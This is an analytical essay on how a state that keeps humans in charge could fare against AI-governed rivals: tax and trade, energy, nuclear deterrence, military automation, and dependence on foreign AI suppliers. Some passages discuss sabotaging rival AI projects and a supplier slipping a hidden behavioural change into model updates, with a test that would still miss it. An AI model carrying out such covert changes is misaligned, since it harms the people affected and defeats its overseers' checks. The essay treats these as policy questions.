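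Companies respond strongly to taxes, and Ireland's 12.5 per cent corporate tax rate helped attract many of the largest American technology and drug companies. But Denmark and Sweden have stayed rich with high overall taxation, because companies also want educated workers, good infrastructure and courts they can trust. A holdout could compete on these things. It could also compete on approval times if it published the conditions for a permit in advance and let any project that met them go ahead.

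### Tax competition

Companies can also move their profits abroad without moving their operations. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that multinational companies transfer the ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. The country where their customers live then collects little tax. Tax competition between countries has helped to halve the average headline corporate tax rate in rich countries since the early 1980s. But corporate tax revenue hasn't fallen as a share of GDP, so governments have lost less revenue than the fall in rates would imply.

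Keeping human decision-makers needn't make a state much more expensive to run. In rich countries, pay for all government employees comes to roughly a tenth of GDP, and most of them are teachers, nurses, police officers or others who don't decide policy. If the people who do decide policy cost 1 per cent of GDP, a state that replaced them with AI could use the savings to cut taxes by at most that much. Automation creates a bigger fiscal problem by shrinking the wages that governments tax, but delegating states face that problem too.

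Irwin and colleagues propose a *token tax*, a charge on AI use at the point of sale. Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies bill for their services. With a 10 per cent tax, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. It would owe the tax in the customer's country, so it couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centres abroad. The tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. A company could still avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own machines, and Irwin and colleagues don't have a finished solution to that.

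Foreign governments may also retaliate. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. In June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks, Canada withdrew a similar tax just before the first payments were due. A small holdout acting alone would probably give in too. Irwin and colleagues suggest regional coalitions, and point out that the European Union passed its data protection law and its AI Act despite American opposition.

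### Emigration of skilled people

Skilled people may leave if they can earn more or pay less tax elsewhere. Losing them would hurt a holdout more than most states, because it needs people who can disagree with an AI system's advice, and a few hundred of them could make up much of a finance ministry's expertise.

Irwin and colleagues cite Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), who followed the most successful inventors across countries and found that top tax rates significantly affected where these inventors chose to live. Foreign inventors responded far more than those living in their own country. This suggests that a holdout would have more trouble recruiting talent from abroad than keeping its own. It could pay its most important officials what they would earn in business, as Singapore does with its ministers.

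Past emigration may be a poor guide, though, because it depended on jobs in the destination. A delegating state with an automated economy might have little work to offer a foreign economist. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could either rise or fall under full automation, depending partly on how much natural resources limit production. If wages fall, people who live on investments would gain the most from leaving, and some others might move to the holdout because people still run it.

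### What would a holdout sell?

Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, so a holdout's companies would not necessarily lose all their customers to cheaper foreign rivals. The theory of *comparative advantage* explains why. Suppose a day's work in a delegating state produces either 20 machines or 20 tonnes of grain, while a day's work in the holdout produces either 1 machine or 4 tonnes. To make one machine, the delegating state gives up 1 tonne of grain and the holdout gives up 4. If they trade at 2 tonnes per machine, the holdout gives up 2 tonnes for each machine instead of 4, and the delegating state gets 2 tonnes for each machine instead of 1.

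Now suppose the delegating state becomes ten times better at making both machines and grain. It still gives up 1 tonne of grain for each machine it makes, so comparative advantage still lets the holdout trade on the same terms and gain as much as before. But a day's work in the delegating state now produces 200 machines, and that state can put some of its output into weapons, which could shift the balance of power in its favor.

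The protection is also limited, because it guarantees only that trade leaves a country better off than no trade, and the terms can get worse. If the delegating state became 100 times better at growing grain but no better at making machines, a tonne of grain would buy very few machines. A delegating state might also stop buying from the holdout for political reasons, or because dealing with slower customs officials cost more than the trade saved. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade could cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, leaving the largest economy still the largest. A small holdout would have far more to lose from such a break than its rival.

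Importing AI brings a less obvious difficulty. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models a small economy whose companies replace local work with AI agents from abroad. An exporter that uses agents can sell more and so earn the foreign currency to pay for them. An accounting firm with only local customers sends part of its revenue abroad without earning anything there. When trade balances, residents can spend

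*E* = (1 − *μ*_T) *Y*_T / (*γ*_T + *γ*_N *μ*_N)

*Y*_T is the country's output of goods it can trade internationally. *γ*_T is the share of spending that goes to those goods, and *γ*_N is the share that goes to local services that can use agents. *μ*_T and *μ*_N are the shares of revenue that companies in these two sectors pay to foreign suppliers of agents.

Suppose residents spend 30 per cent of their money on tradable goods and 40 per cent on such services. If service companies start paying 20 per cent of their revenue to foreign suppliers, the denominator rises from 0.30 to 0.38. Residents' spending then falls by 21 per cent unless the country produces 27 per cent more tradable goods. But local services become cheaper, so residents may still be able to consume more than before.

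Wider use of AI agents can reduce real value added when wages have fallen so low that people stop working instead of accepting less. In a model that uses Brazil's economy as its reference, Levy Yeyati finds that this happens in local services if the foreign supplier keeps more than about 15 per cent of the saving, even if the agents cost almost nothing to run. For exporters, the threshold is about 66 per cent. Nobody has yet observed how much of the saving foreign suppliers keep.

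Levy Yeyati also expects suppliers to raise their prices at renewal, because the local skills that customers could have gone back to will have declined. A delegating state that imported its agents would have the same problems, so they come from depending on foreign AI, whether humans or AI govern. Competition between suppliers would help. Forethought expects German factories to keep most of the gains if several AI companies compete for their business, but to lose most of them if one company has a monopoly. A supplier could also refuse to sell, which would leave the holdout without chips, models or cloud services.

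### Energy and land

The holdout in the table with 3 per cent growth becomes richer every year, and its citizens might not mind that other countries are richer still unless those countries drive up the price of things they need. Data centres and robot factories use a lot of electricity, and because countries trade oil, gas and coal, a holdout can face higher fuel prices even if it has no data centres.

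In 2022, after Russia cut its gas deliveries, European countries bought liquefied gas that had previously gone elsewhere. Pakistan and Bangladesh had not become poorer in any ordinary sense, but they couldn't match the prices that richer European countries paid, and both had long power cuts.

Suppose a household in a holdout state spends 10 per cent of its income on energy, and its income grows by 3 per cent a year for ten years, or 34 per cent in total. If the price of energy quadruples over that time, buying the same amount takes 40 per cent of the household's original income, and it has only 5 per cent more to spend on everything else. If the price rises fivefold, the household is worse off than before. Even a holdout content with its own growth therefore can't ignore its rivals' growth, which could raise the price of energy.

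A holdout that produces its own electricity from sunlight, wind or nuclear power can partly separate its electricity prices from the world market if it limits exports. It can also limit foreign purchases of land, as New Zealand did in 2018 when it barred most foreigners from buying existing homes. Such limits protect tenants but reduce what owners can get by selling, so owners may lobby against them. Alternatively, the state could let prices rise, tax the increase in land values, and pay the money out to its citizens.

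### Assets that would help

A holdout that exports energy, copper or another scarce input would gain from the same price rises that hurt its neighbours. Resources are also hard to move abroad, so the state can tax them without driving them away. But they give stronger states a reason to interfere.

A large home market also gives a holdout power over foreign companies. Companies usually follow the European Union's rules because refusing would cut them off from about 450 million people, most of them fairly rich. A holdout with five million people has little of this power unless it joins a larger market, whose other members would then have a say in its rules. The power also shrinks as the market's share of world spending falls, which would happen quickly to a holdout with slow growth.

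The holdout could also share in its rivals' growth by investing in their companies. Irwin and colleagues mention sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money on behalf of its citizens, as a possible supplement to a token tax. Norway, which has the best-known fund, put its oil revenue into foreign shares and bonds. It has fewer than six million people and now owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares.

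The holdout that grows by 3 per cent a year while its rival grows by 10 could substantially narrow the income gap by investing in the rival's economy. If it starts with a fund worth a full year of GDP, earns a 10 per cent annual return and reinvests all the income, the fund will be worth 3.7 times the holdout's GDP after 20 years. The rival's national income will then be 2.4 times the holdout's, compared with 3.7 times without the fund, because the fund's income counts as the holdout's instead of the rival's. But few countries could save a year's output in advance, and the holdout would have to leave the money alone for 20 years.

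The return may also be lower, because share prices already include the growth investors expect. A fund earns unusually large profits only if AI does better than that. The most valuable AI companies might not sell shares to a foreign government at all. Income that doesn't come from citizens' work could also make the government less dependent on them.

The fund's biggest weakness would be that rivals could seize its assets. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine. A holdout could spread its investments across several countries that were unlikely to act together, and spend part of the income on power stations and computers at home, which a foreign court couldn't freeze.

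## Could a holdout deter attack and resist threats?

A holdout can deter a delegating state that it couldn't defeat, but it has to make the attacker lose more than it would gain. It can do this by *denial*, which means stopping the attack or making it slow and expensive, or by *punishment*, which means doing so much damage in return that victory isn't worth having.

Suppose a delegating state values a holdout's land and factories at 100 and expects to lose 30 in taking them, so an attack would gain it 70. Now add a 10 per cent chance of retaliation that would do 5,000 of damage. The attacker's expected loss rises to 530, and the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 1.4 per cent. Leaders don't put numbers on their cities like this, but the example shows how a weak state can be safe when the punishment it threatens is so large that it deters even if it is unlikely.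 Growing richer doesn't help the attacker much, since a richer country has more to lose.

### Nuclear deterrence

Assadi gives the example of North Korea, which has far more political influence than its wealth would suggest because it has nuclear weapons and a mass of artillery within range of Seoul. He puts its economy at about a twentieth of South Korea's. More recent figures show a wider gap. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the South's central bank estimates the North's 2025 national income at 48.5 trillion won, or 1.8 per cent of the South's 2,717 trillion. If a holdout and its rival started with equal economies, and the holdout grew by 3 per cent a year while its rival grew by 10, the holdout would take 61 years to fall that far behind.

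North Korea's example probably makes nuclear weapons look a little more effective as a deterrent than they are. North Korean artillery threatened Seoul long before the North's first nuclear test in 2006, and China has its own reasons for wanting the North to survive. Few holdouts would also want to live as North Koreans do.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), and explained to 80,000 Hours in March 2026, that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear-armed states depends less on which is stronger than on which cares more and will run a higher risk of escalation. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't push Russia very far on anything Russia considers vital. This limits coercion, most of all where a state's territory or the survival of its regime is at stake.

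An attempt to replace a holdout's ministers with AI systems would clearly fall into that category, but nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over tariffs or fishing. A nuclear-armed holdout could therefore expect to keep its form of government and still lose many smaller disputes.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. A holdout that started to build them would give its rivals a reason to attack before it finished. Rivals attacked Poland for roughly this reason when it tried to reform.

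### Could AI expose the weapons?

Punishment depends on a *second strike*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A rival could remove this ability by destroying all the weapons first, cutting leaders off from their forces, or shooting down whatever the surviving forces launched. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, predicted that superintelligence would bring "impenetrable missile defense". Whether AI could do this is disputed.

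Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, only low-frequency sound travels far in it, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones, but the defender can jam the sensors or use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

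Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that these obstacles are mostly a matter of money, and that AI could remove them by the mid-2030s. In some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake that satellite radar can detect. In clear weather, lasers on satellites could detect even a stationary submarine, down to a depth of about 200 metres. A country that could build such satellites cheaply might cover the oceans with them, then send underwater drones to follow the submarines they found. The same radar would help it find the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles.

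To prevent retaliation, an attacker has to find and destroy all of the defender's missile trucks at once. If the defender has 60 trucks and the attacker can destroy each with 90 per cent reliability, the chance that at least one survives is 99.8 per cent. If AI raises the reliability to 99 per cent, that chance falls to 45 per cent. The defender can raise it to 70 per cent by doubling the number of trucks, or can confuse the search with netting and dummy vehicles, which don't require advanced AI. These figures assume that each truck survives or fails independently, but an attacker that broke into the network that carries launch orders might stop all of them together.

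A holdout with a small arsenal would be much easier to disarm. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because most weapons are then in known places and only a few submarines are hidden. Britain has four missile submarines and usually keeps one at sea, so an attacker that couldn't disarm Russia might need to find only that one submarine to disarm Britain.

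The disagreement over missile defence is about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side that builds missiles wins. Pimpale suggests that AI could cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 by automating engineering and administration. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Decoys are also cheaper than interceptors, and AI might make them cheaper still.

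Pimpale's figures don't quite support the tenfold cost reduction that Pimpale expects. They come from the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all that work at no cost, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of their present level. For a tenfold reduction, everything else, including welding, materials and bought components, would also have to become 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Some components may become that much cheaper. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts cost a few thousand. But savings that large on everything else would require more than cheap engineering, and would depend partly on factories.

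An attacker also can't rehearse the strike, so its leader would have to launch hundreds of warheads trusting that a system never used in a real attack had located every target. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the work of Edward Geist, who thinks AI may help deception more than detection and so act as a "fog of war machine". Even if the attack killed the holdout's government, retaliation could follow. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case.

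All this reassurance depends on the defender having time to adapt. A holdout could easily see a rival's new satellites but not its better software for reading existing intelligence, so it might not learn that the rival could find its launchers until it was too late. The United States tracked Soviet submarines well between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the Soviet navy was slow to respond. A holdout that took five years to approve a new decoy would run the same risk against a faster opponent.

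Fear of such a breakthrough could be dangerous even if the breakthrough never came. LawAI expects countries that doubt their deterrent to adopt high-risk strategies to preserve it. They might move their missile trucks faster, which causes accidents, or let junior commanders launch missiles. On balance, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument for the large nuclear powers over the next decade or so. A country with one submarine at sea would be unwise to rely on that argument.

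### Offence and defence without nuclear weapons

A holdout without nuclear weapons has to rely mainly on denial, so its security depends heavily on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that this can change as both sides invest more. When two small armies face each other across a long border, the attacker can usually find a gap. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, further increases on both sides tend to help the defender.

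They apply similar reasoning to software flaws, which a simple model can illustrate. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender finds and repairs each one with probability *d*. The number the attacker can use is, on average,

*N* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

If there are 100 flaws and the attacker and the holdout each find 10 per cent of them, the attacker finds 9 that the holdout misses and can use those. If each finds half, the attacker can use 25. At 90 per cent the number falls to 9, and at 99 per cent to about 1. Better AI on both sides therefore increases the number of usable flaws at first and then reduces it. But if the attacker finds 99 per cent and the holdout only 90, about 10 flaws remain open, and the attacker may need only one, so a holdout would want defensive AI as good as anybody's.

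AI can already find such flaws. Pimpale cites Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and thinks attackers could use flaws found this way to confuse or delay a country's missile warning system, though probably not to take it over. But defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, and Winter-Levy considers it an open question which side will gain.

Drones have helped both defenders and attackers in the war in Ukraine. Near the front, cheap drones can spot and hit almost anything that moves in the open, so an attacker struggles to gather tanks for a breakthrough. Ukraine has resisted a country with roughly ten times its economic output, although it had a lot of foreign money and weapons. It also drove much of Russia's fleet away from the Ukrainian coast with hardly any navy. But drones have also made it possible to attack far behind the front. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled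 drones deep into Russia and struck bombers at their airfields, and Russia has sent so many long-range drones against Ukrainian power stations that stopping them is expensive.

It is encouraging for a holdout that the useful weapons were cheap and that a fairly poor country could make them, but the same fact may favour a delegating state with automated factories. If that state's economy were 3.7 times as large as the holdout's, as in the case of 20 years of unequal growth, it could send several drones for every one the holdout built. The holdout would need a defence much cheaper than the attack, or enough weapons in stock to make its border too densely defended to penetrate.

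A weak state can survive even if defence isn't stronger than attack, though. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant*, a forum post, argues that weapons nobody can stop might protect people who would otherwise be outcompeted, and it also cites North Korea. Assadi's condition of a strong defensive advantage is thus broader than it sounds, because a holdout can be safe if nobody can break in or if nobody can stop it from retaliating. Safety through retaliation is less pleasant, and it becomes more dangerous as more states acquire it.

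### Where there is no time to ask a minister

Some military decisions already have to be made too fast for people to make them. The American Phalanx, a ship's gun that entered service around 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without an order once the crew has switched it to automatic. Using it did not make the United States a delegating state, because the crew decided when to switch it on and it could fire only at things that came close.

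| Threat | Time available | What has to be automatic | What people can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile or drone close to a ship or base | Seconds | Firing at it | When to switch the system on, and what counts as a target |
| Intrusion into a network | Minutes to hours | Disconnecting the holdout's own machines | Whether to strike back |
| Missile from a submarine 2,000 km away | About 10 minutes | Tracking and interception | Very little, unless they planned for it |
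| Missile from another continent | Under 30 minutes | Tracking and interception | Whether to respond before it lands |
| Retaliation by submarines that have survived | Days or longer | Nothing | Whether, when and against what |

A holdout could therefore adopt a rule that lets AI act at once against incoming weapons and on the holdout's own computers, but requires people to decide on anything that damages another country. A mistake by the AI under this rule could still kill people, for example if it shot down an airliner, but would be unlikely to start a war by itself.

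Interceptors run out, so it is often better to destroy launchers in the rival's territory than to keep shooting down what they launch. If the rival's AI moves its launchers every few minutes, they will be gone before a minister has read the request to strike them. The holdout's cabinet could give AI systems permission in advance to strike any launcher that has just fired within a stated area, once the cabinet has declared war. People would still decide whether to fight, but because nobody can reverse a strike, their control would depend entirely on the conditions they had set. Those conditions would have to be narrow enough for officials to predict what the systems would do. Shelters, spare ammunition and dispersed bases would also help the country absorb the first hour of an attack, giving its leaders that hour to decide how to respond.

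The last row of the table matters most for human government. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more confident states are in their second strike, the less likely they are to automate nuclear forces in dangerous ways. Leaders who know their submarines will survive can wait to find out what happened, while those who expect to lose everything within minutes have a reason to launch on a warning or let others launch for them. Horowitz adds that fast conventional war could have the same effect if a government feared losing before it could make a reasoned decision.

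Waiting helped in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American attack and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a malfunction. An AI system doing his job would have to learn from simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones. Horowitz also gives reasons for calm. Armed forces test their systems strictly and want them to work, and leaders dislike limiting their own choices. Four nuclear powers, including China and the United States, have said that they won't integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. He admits that there is little evidence so far on either side.

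Keeping a person in charge of the last step isn't enough if AI has prepared everything before it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out the more creative ones. A holdout would need officers who had practised proposing an option of their own in ten minutes.

### Threats, sabotage and outside pressure

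A rival has many ways to hurt a holdout without invading it. It could cut undersea cables, shut down a power station for a night, or threaten to do either before an important vote. Deterrence works badly against these tactics because the holdout may not be sure who is responsible, and no single attack does enough harm to justify a war. According to Winter-Levy, sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns have an extremely mixed record of coercing nuclear-armed states. That record is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons.

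Influence operations suit this conflict unusually well, because a rival doesn't need to defeat the holdout if it can persuade voters that their ministers are slow and incompetent and that an AI system would do better. These claims might even be true. A holdout that suppressed them would damage the public debate that makes human government worth keeping, so it would have to answer them, preferably by having ministers who govern competently.

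States have often tried to change how other states are governed. Krasner's *Changing state structures* cites John Owen's count of 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which a state used force to promote institutions in another. The interveners usually promoted institutions like their own. They chose strategically important but unstable targets, and intervened most often when states felt insecure and ideological divisions crossed borders, as in the Reformation and the Cold War.

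We don't know whether government by AI would ever divide the world in that way. Delegating states might not care how a small country's ministries work, as long as it kept selling them copper. But if they came to see human governments as unpredictable, or feared that their own citizens would want one, Owen's pattern would be a bad sign for the holdout. The pattern also suggests that a holdout can protect itself by being stable at home.

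Krasner gives equal attention to changes that governments agree to. Trade and investment treaties between rich and developing countries usually include clauses on institutional reform, and candidates for the European Union must accept tens of thousands of rules before they join. A bloc of delegating states could offer a holdout access to its market if the holdout automated its customs decisions. Each clause might be a sensible bargain, but a holdout could sign many before it noticed how few decisions were left to humans.

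A crisis makes these bargains harder to refuse. In 2003 the government of the Solomon Islands was close to collapse after armed gangs robbed the treasury. It asked its neighbours for help, and an Australian-led mission took over the auditor general's office and parts of the police and courts. The country's leaders would have preferred to keep control but no longer could. A bankrupt holdout might accept a foreign AI system in its finance ministry for the same reason.

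### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose *Superintelligence Strategy* also describes the pressure to delegate, propose a form of deterrence aimed at AI projects. They expect that if a state tried to build an AI system that could dominate its rivals, any rival great power would spy on the project and then sabotage it with cyberattacks. If those failed, the rival might attack power stations or data centres. Since every such project would be vulnerable, no state could expect to complete a bid for dominance. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and want states to make it stable by agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses.

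The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear strike is hard to mistake and retaliation follows it, but sabotage has to come before the harm, when all anyone can see is a large computing project with an unclear purpose. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the arguments on whether China would notice an American breakthrough in time. China probably would if the lead built up over months or years, but it could miss a sudden improvement in algorithms, which needs no new buildings. Pimpale adds that sabotage is useful only early on, because a rival with a large lead has already trained the systems that matter.

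IAPS also records the more basic objection that if even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, a rival's AI project is less threatening than the proposal assumes, and bombing a data centre to stop it would be the greater danger. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues depends on nuclear deterrence being fragile, so someone persuaded by Winter-Levy and Lalwani has much less reason to want it.

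A holdout without advanced AI would mostly be a bystander. It would have no AI project worth sabotaging, though hosting data centres for foreign companies could make it a target in someone else's conflict. It also couldn't threaten to sabotage other states' projects. A small country may have good hackers, but firing missiles at a great power's data centre would start a war it would lose.

A holdout could still benefit if the great powers kept one another from dominating the world. The benefit would be incomplete, because this would limit AI's capabilities but not how governments use it. Two rivals with equally capable systems could both put AI in charge of their ministries. Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology faster when power was spread more evenly, so such a balance might preserve a holdout's independence while increasing the pressure to delegate.

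### Protection by an ally

Most states that can't deter an attack alone look for a protector. Krasner cites David Lake, who describes such relationships as a kind of contract in which the stronger state provides security and the weaker one makes commitments about its policies and sometimes its institutions. Micronesia and the Marshall Islands have formally contracted with the United States for their defence and are still recognised as sovereign states.

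No protector is known to have asked an ally to delegate decisions to AI, but joint operations would give one an obvious reason to. In a shared air defence network, for example, the protector's AI might assign each incoming missile to the best-placed launcher within two seconds. If the holdout's launchers waited a minute for an officer's approval, a missile travelling at 2 kilometres a second would cover 120 kilometres. The protector might ask the holdout to accept automatic orders, or it might leave the holdout's launchers out of its plans.

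The holdout could reasonably accept automatic orders for interception but insist on its own approval for strikes on foreign territory. The Thor nuclear missiles that the United States placed in Britain in the late 1950s are a partial precedent, since a launch required a British officer and an American officer to turn separate keys. Humans made the decisions in both governments, so the arrangement slowed neither of them much. A protector that delegated its own decisions to AI would lose more by waiting for its ally's approval, and could reasonably ask what it got in return.

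Protection also depends on whether the enemy believes in it. American soldiers in South Korea help to deter an attack partly because an attack would kill some of them, and the American public would demand a response. If a protector stationed only machines abroad, an attack would kill none of its soldiers there, so its public would probably put less pressure on it to respond. Assadi mentions a speculative idea that could solve this, in which two parties jointly build robots that enforce an agreement by themselves. Such a guarantee might be very credible, but it would also let machines take both countries to war, and a holdout has more reason to keep that decision in human hands than any other.

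A holdout might prefer to ally with other holdouts, if any of them had nuclear weapons. Pimpale notes that an attacker facing an alliance like NATO may have to disarm several countries at once. An attacker with an 80 per cent chance of disarming each of three countries has only a 51 per cent chance of disarming all of them, if no single breakthrough exposes all three. But each member would have to be willing to risk its own cities for the others, and a holdout can't be sure of that before an attack.

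## How much do companies and foreign suppliers decide?

Even if no army threatens it, a state that keeps humans in charge may rent the AI its officials use from a foreign company. If the supplier withdraws a system that forecasts benefit claims, the minister can still reject an existing proposal, but her ministry may be unable to work out a new one. The supplier could also keep the service running but change its advice, which would be harder to notice.

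### What could a supplier cut off or change?

A ministry's AI system depends on chips, the data centres that hold them (usually rented as a *cloud* service), a trained model, and regular updates to that model.

| Layer | Who could cut it off | How soon it would hurt | What someone could alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC, or a government that bans exports | Over months or years, because installed chips keep working | Limits built into new chips on where or how they run |
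| Cloud | The company that owns the data centres, or the government whose laws it obeys | Within minutes | Prices, access, and who can read the data |
| Model | Its developer, if it runs on the developer's machines | At once, unless the holdout has its own copy | Which tasks it refuses and what it recommends |
| Updates | The developer | Gradually, as flaws go unrepaired | Almost anything about the model's behaviour |

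Chips are the hardest of these to replace, since very few companies can make the most advanced ones. But an export ban takes time to hurt a country, because the country can keep using the chips it already has. Chinese data centres did so after the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022.

A cloud service can stop much faster. *Oral evidence* (2026) from the British parliament's Business and Trade Committee records its chair, Liam Byrne, raising this risk with Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president. Byrne said that data centres in Virginia ran services that parts of the British state couldn't do without, and asked what would happen if Washington suspended them. Milward thought this unlikely, because technology is one of America's biggest exports and Britain is an old ally. He also pointed to Microsoft's data centres in Britain and to Azure Local, a product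 that can run some kinds of work for a time without an outside connection.

Those data centres would be only a partial substitute. Milward said that Microsoft's cloud offers around 10,000 AI services, of which 1,800 are available from within Britain. If the link abroad failed, a British ministry would lose access to more than four-fifths of the services, although it probably uses only a few of them. Microsoft would also still own the British data centres, and American companies have to obey American orders even at their sites abroad.

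Updates are probably the easiest way to change a government's decisions unnoticed. If a welfare ministry receives 100,000 claims a month, and an update raises the share its AI system recommends refusing from 20 to 21 per cent, the system would recommend refusing 1,000 more people a month. A local office with 500 claims would see about 5 extra refusals, while chance alone typically moves its monthly total by about 9. Statisticians at the ministry could detect the change nationally, but they might attribute it to a different mix of applicants.

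The ministry could settle the question by running both versions on the same 10,000 old claims before it accepted the update. It would need a contract that let it delay updates and keep the old version, and staff who could interpret the results. The test would still miss a deliberately hidden change, such as one that took effect only after a certain date.

### Weaponised interdependence

A few suppliers tend to dominate networks of this kind, and their governments can exploit that. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains that new users usually join a network where most others already are, so a few *hubs* come to handle most of the traffic. Companies build hubs to save money, which unintentionally gives power to the governments with legal authority over those hubs. These governments can collect the information that passes through a hub (the *panopticon effect*) or shut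 others out of it (the *chokepoint effect*). The first term refers to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch everyone.

A government with legal authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States, when its allies agreed, could use SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers, both to obtain information and to cut other countries off. It could also obtain information from internet companies, even without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering those companies to cut other countries off.

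In an ordinary year, the panopticon effect may harm a holdout more than the chokepoint effect. Officials who ask a foreign AI system to test a draft budget or compare negotiating positions reveal to its operator what their government wants and fears. They can encrypt stored files, but the model generally has to process their questions in readable form. Before the First World War, Britain's central position in trade, finance and insurance similarly showed its military planners where strategic goods were going.

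The best-known recent case of a software chokepoint involves the International Criminal Court (ICC). In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan. That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court.

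Microsoft gave Danish media a more precise account, saying it had been in touch with the ICC throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had at no point suspended its services to the court. Milward told the British committee that the ICC, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect Khan. Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, replied that Khan had still been cut off and that the same could happen to Britain.

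These accounts mostly agree that the court kept its services and its prosecutor, Khan, lost his. They mainly disagree about who made the decision. For a state that keeps humans in government, that matters less than why a decision was needed. American companies that served Khan risked up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A foreign sanctions list could likewise determine which of that state's officials can use their computers.

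By the end of 2025 the sanctions covered eleven people at the court. Trump also considered sanctioning the whole institution. Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer who studies the court's technology, expects that this would halt its work. An unnamed source told Justice Info that the court needs digital systems even to pay its staff, run its security and order its catering. The threat alone led staff to spend time on contingency plans and the court to back up evidence in case Microsoft had to withdraw. Suppliers that aren't sure what the law forbids may also withdraw more services than it requires.

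Other countries can also use chokepoints against the United States. China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, before Washington announced a framework deal with it in June 2025. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* treats that deal as the start of a period in which other countries do to the United States what it has done to them. A holdout that controlled something equally scarce could bargain for reliable access to AI. Most small countries have nothing comparable, but the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

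### When the state puts pressure on its supplier

The United States government has also used its power against an American supplier. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense. The department began using Claude in March 2025 and that September insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

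The department wouldn't accept these either. It held that a vendor shouldn't dictate how the department uses technology it has bought, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. Days later, in February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut their ties with Anthropic.

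Two courts have since reached opposite results, under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one version of the designation as "illegal and baseless", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one, so the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. That ruling doesn't cover the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

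The case is not over. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

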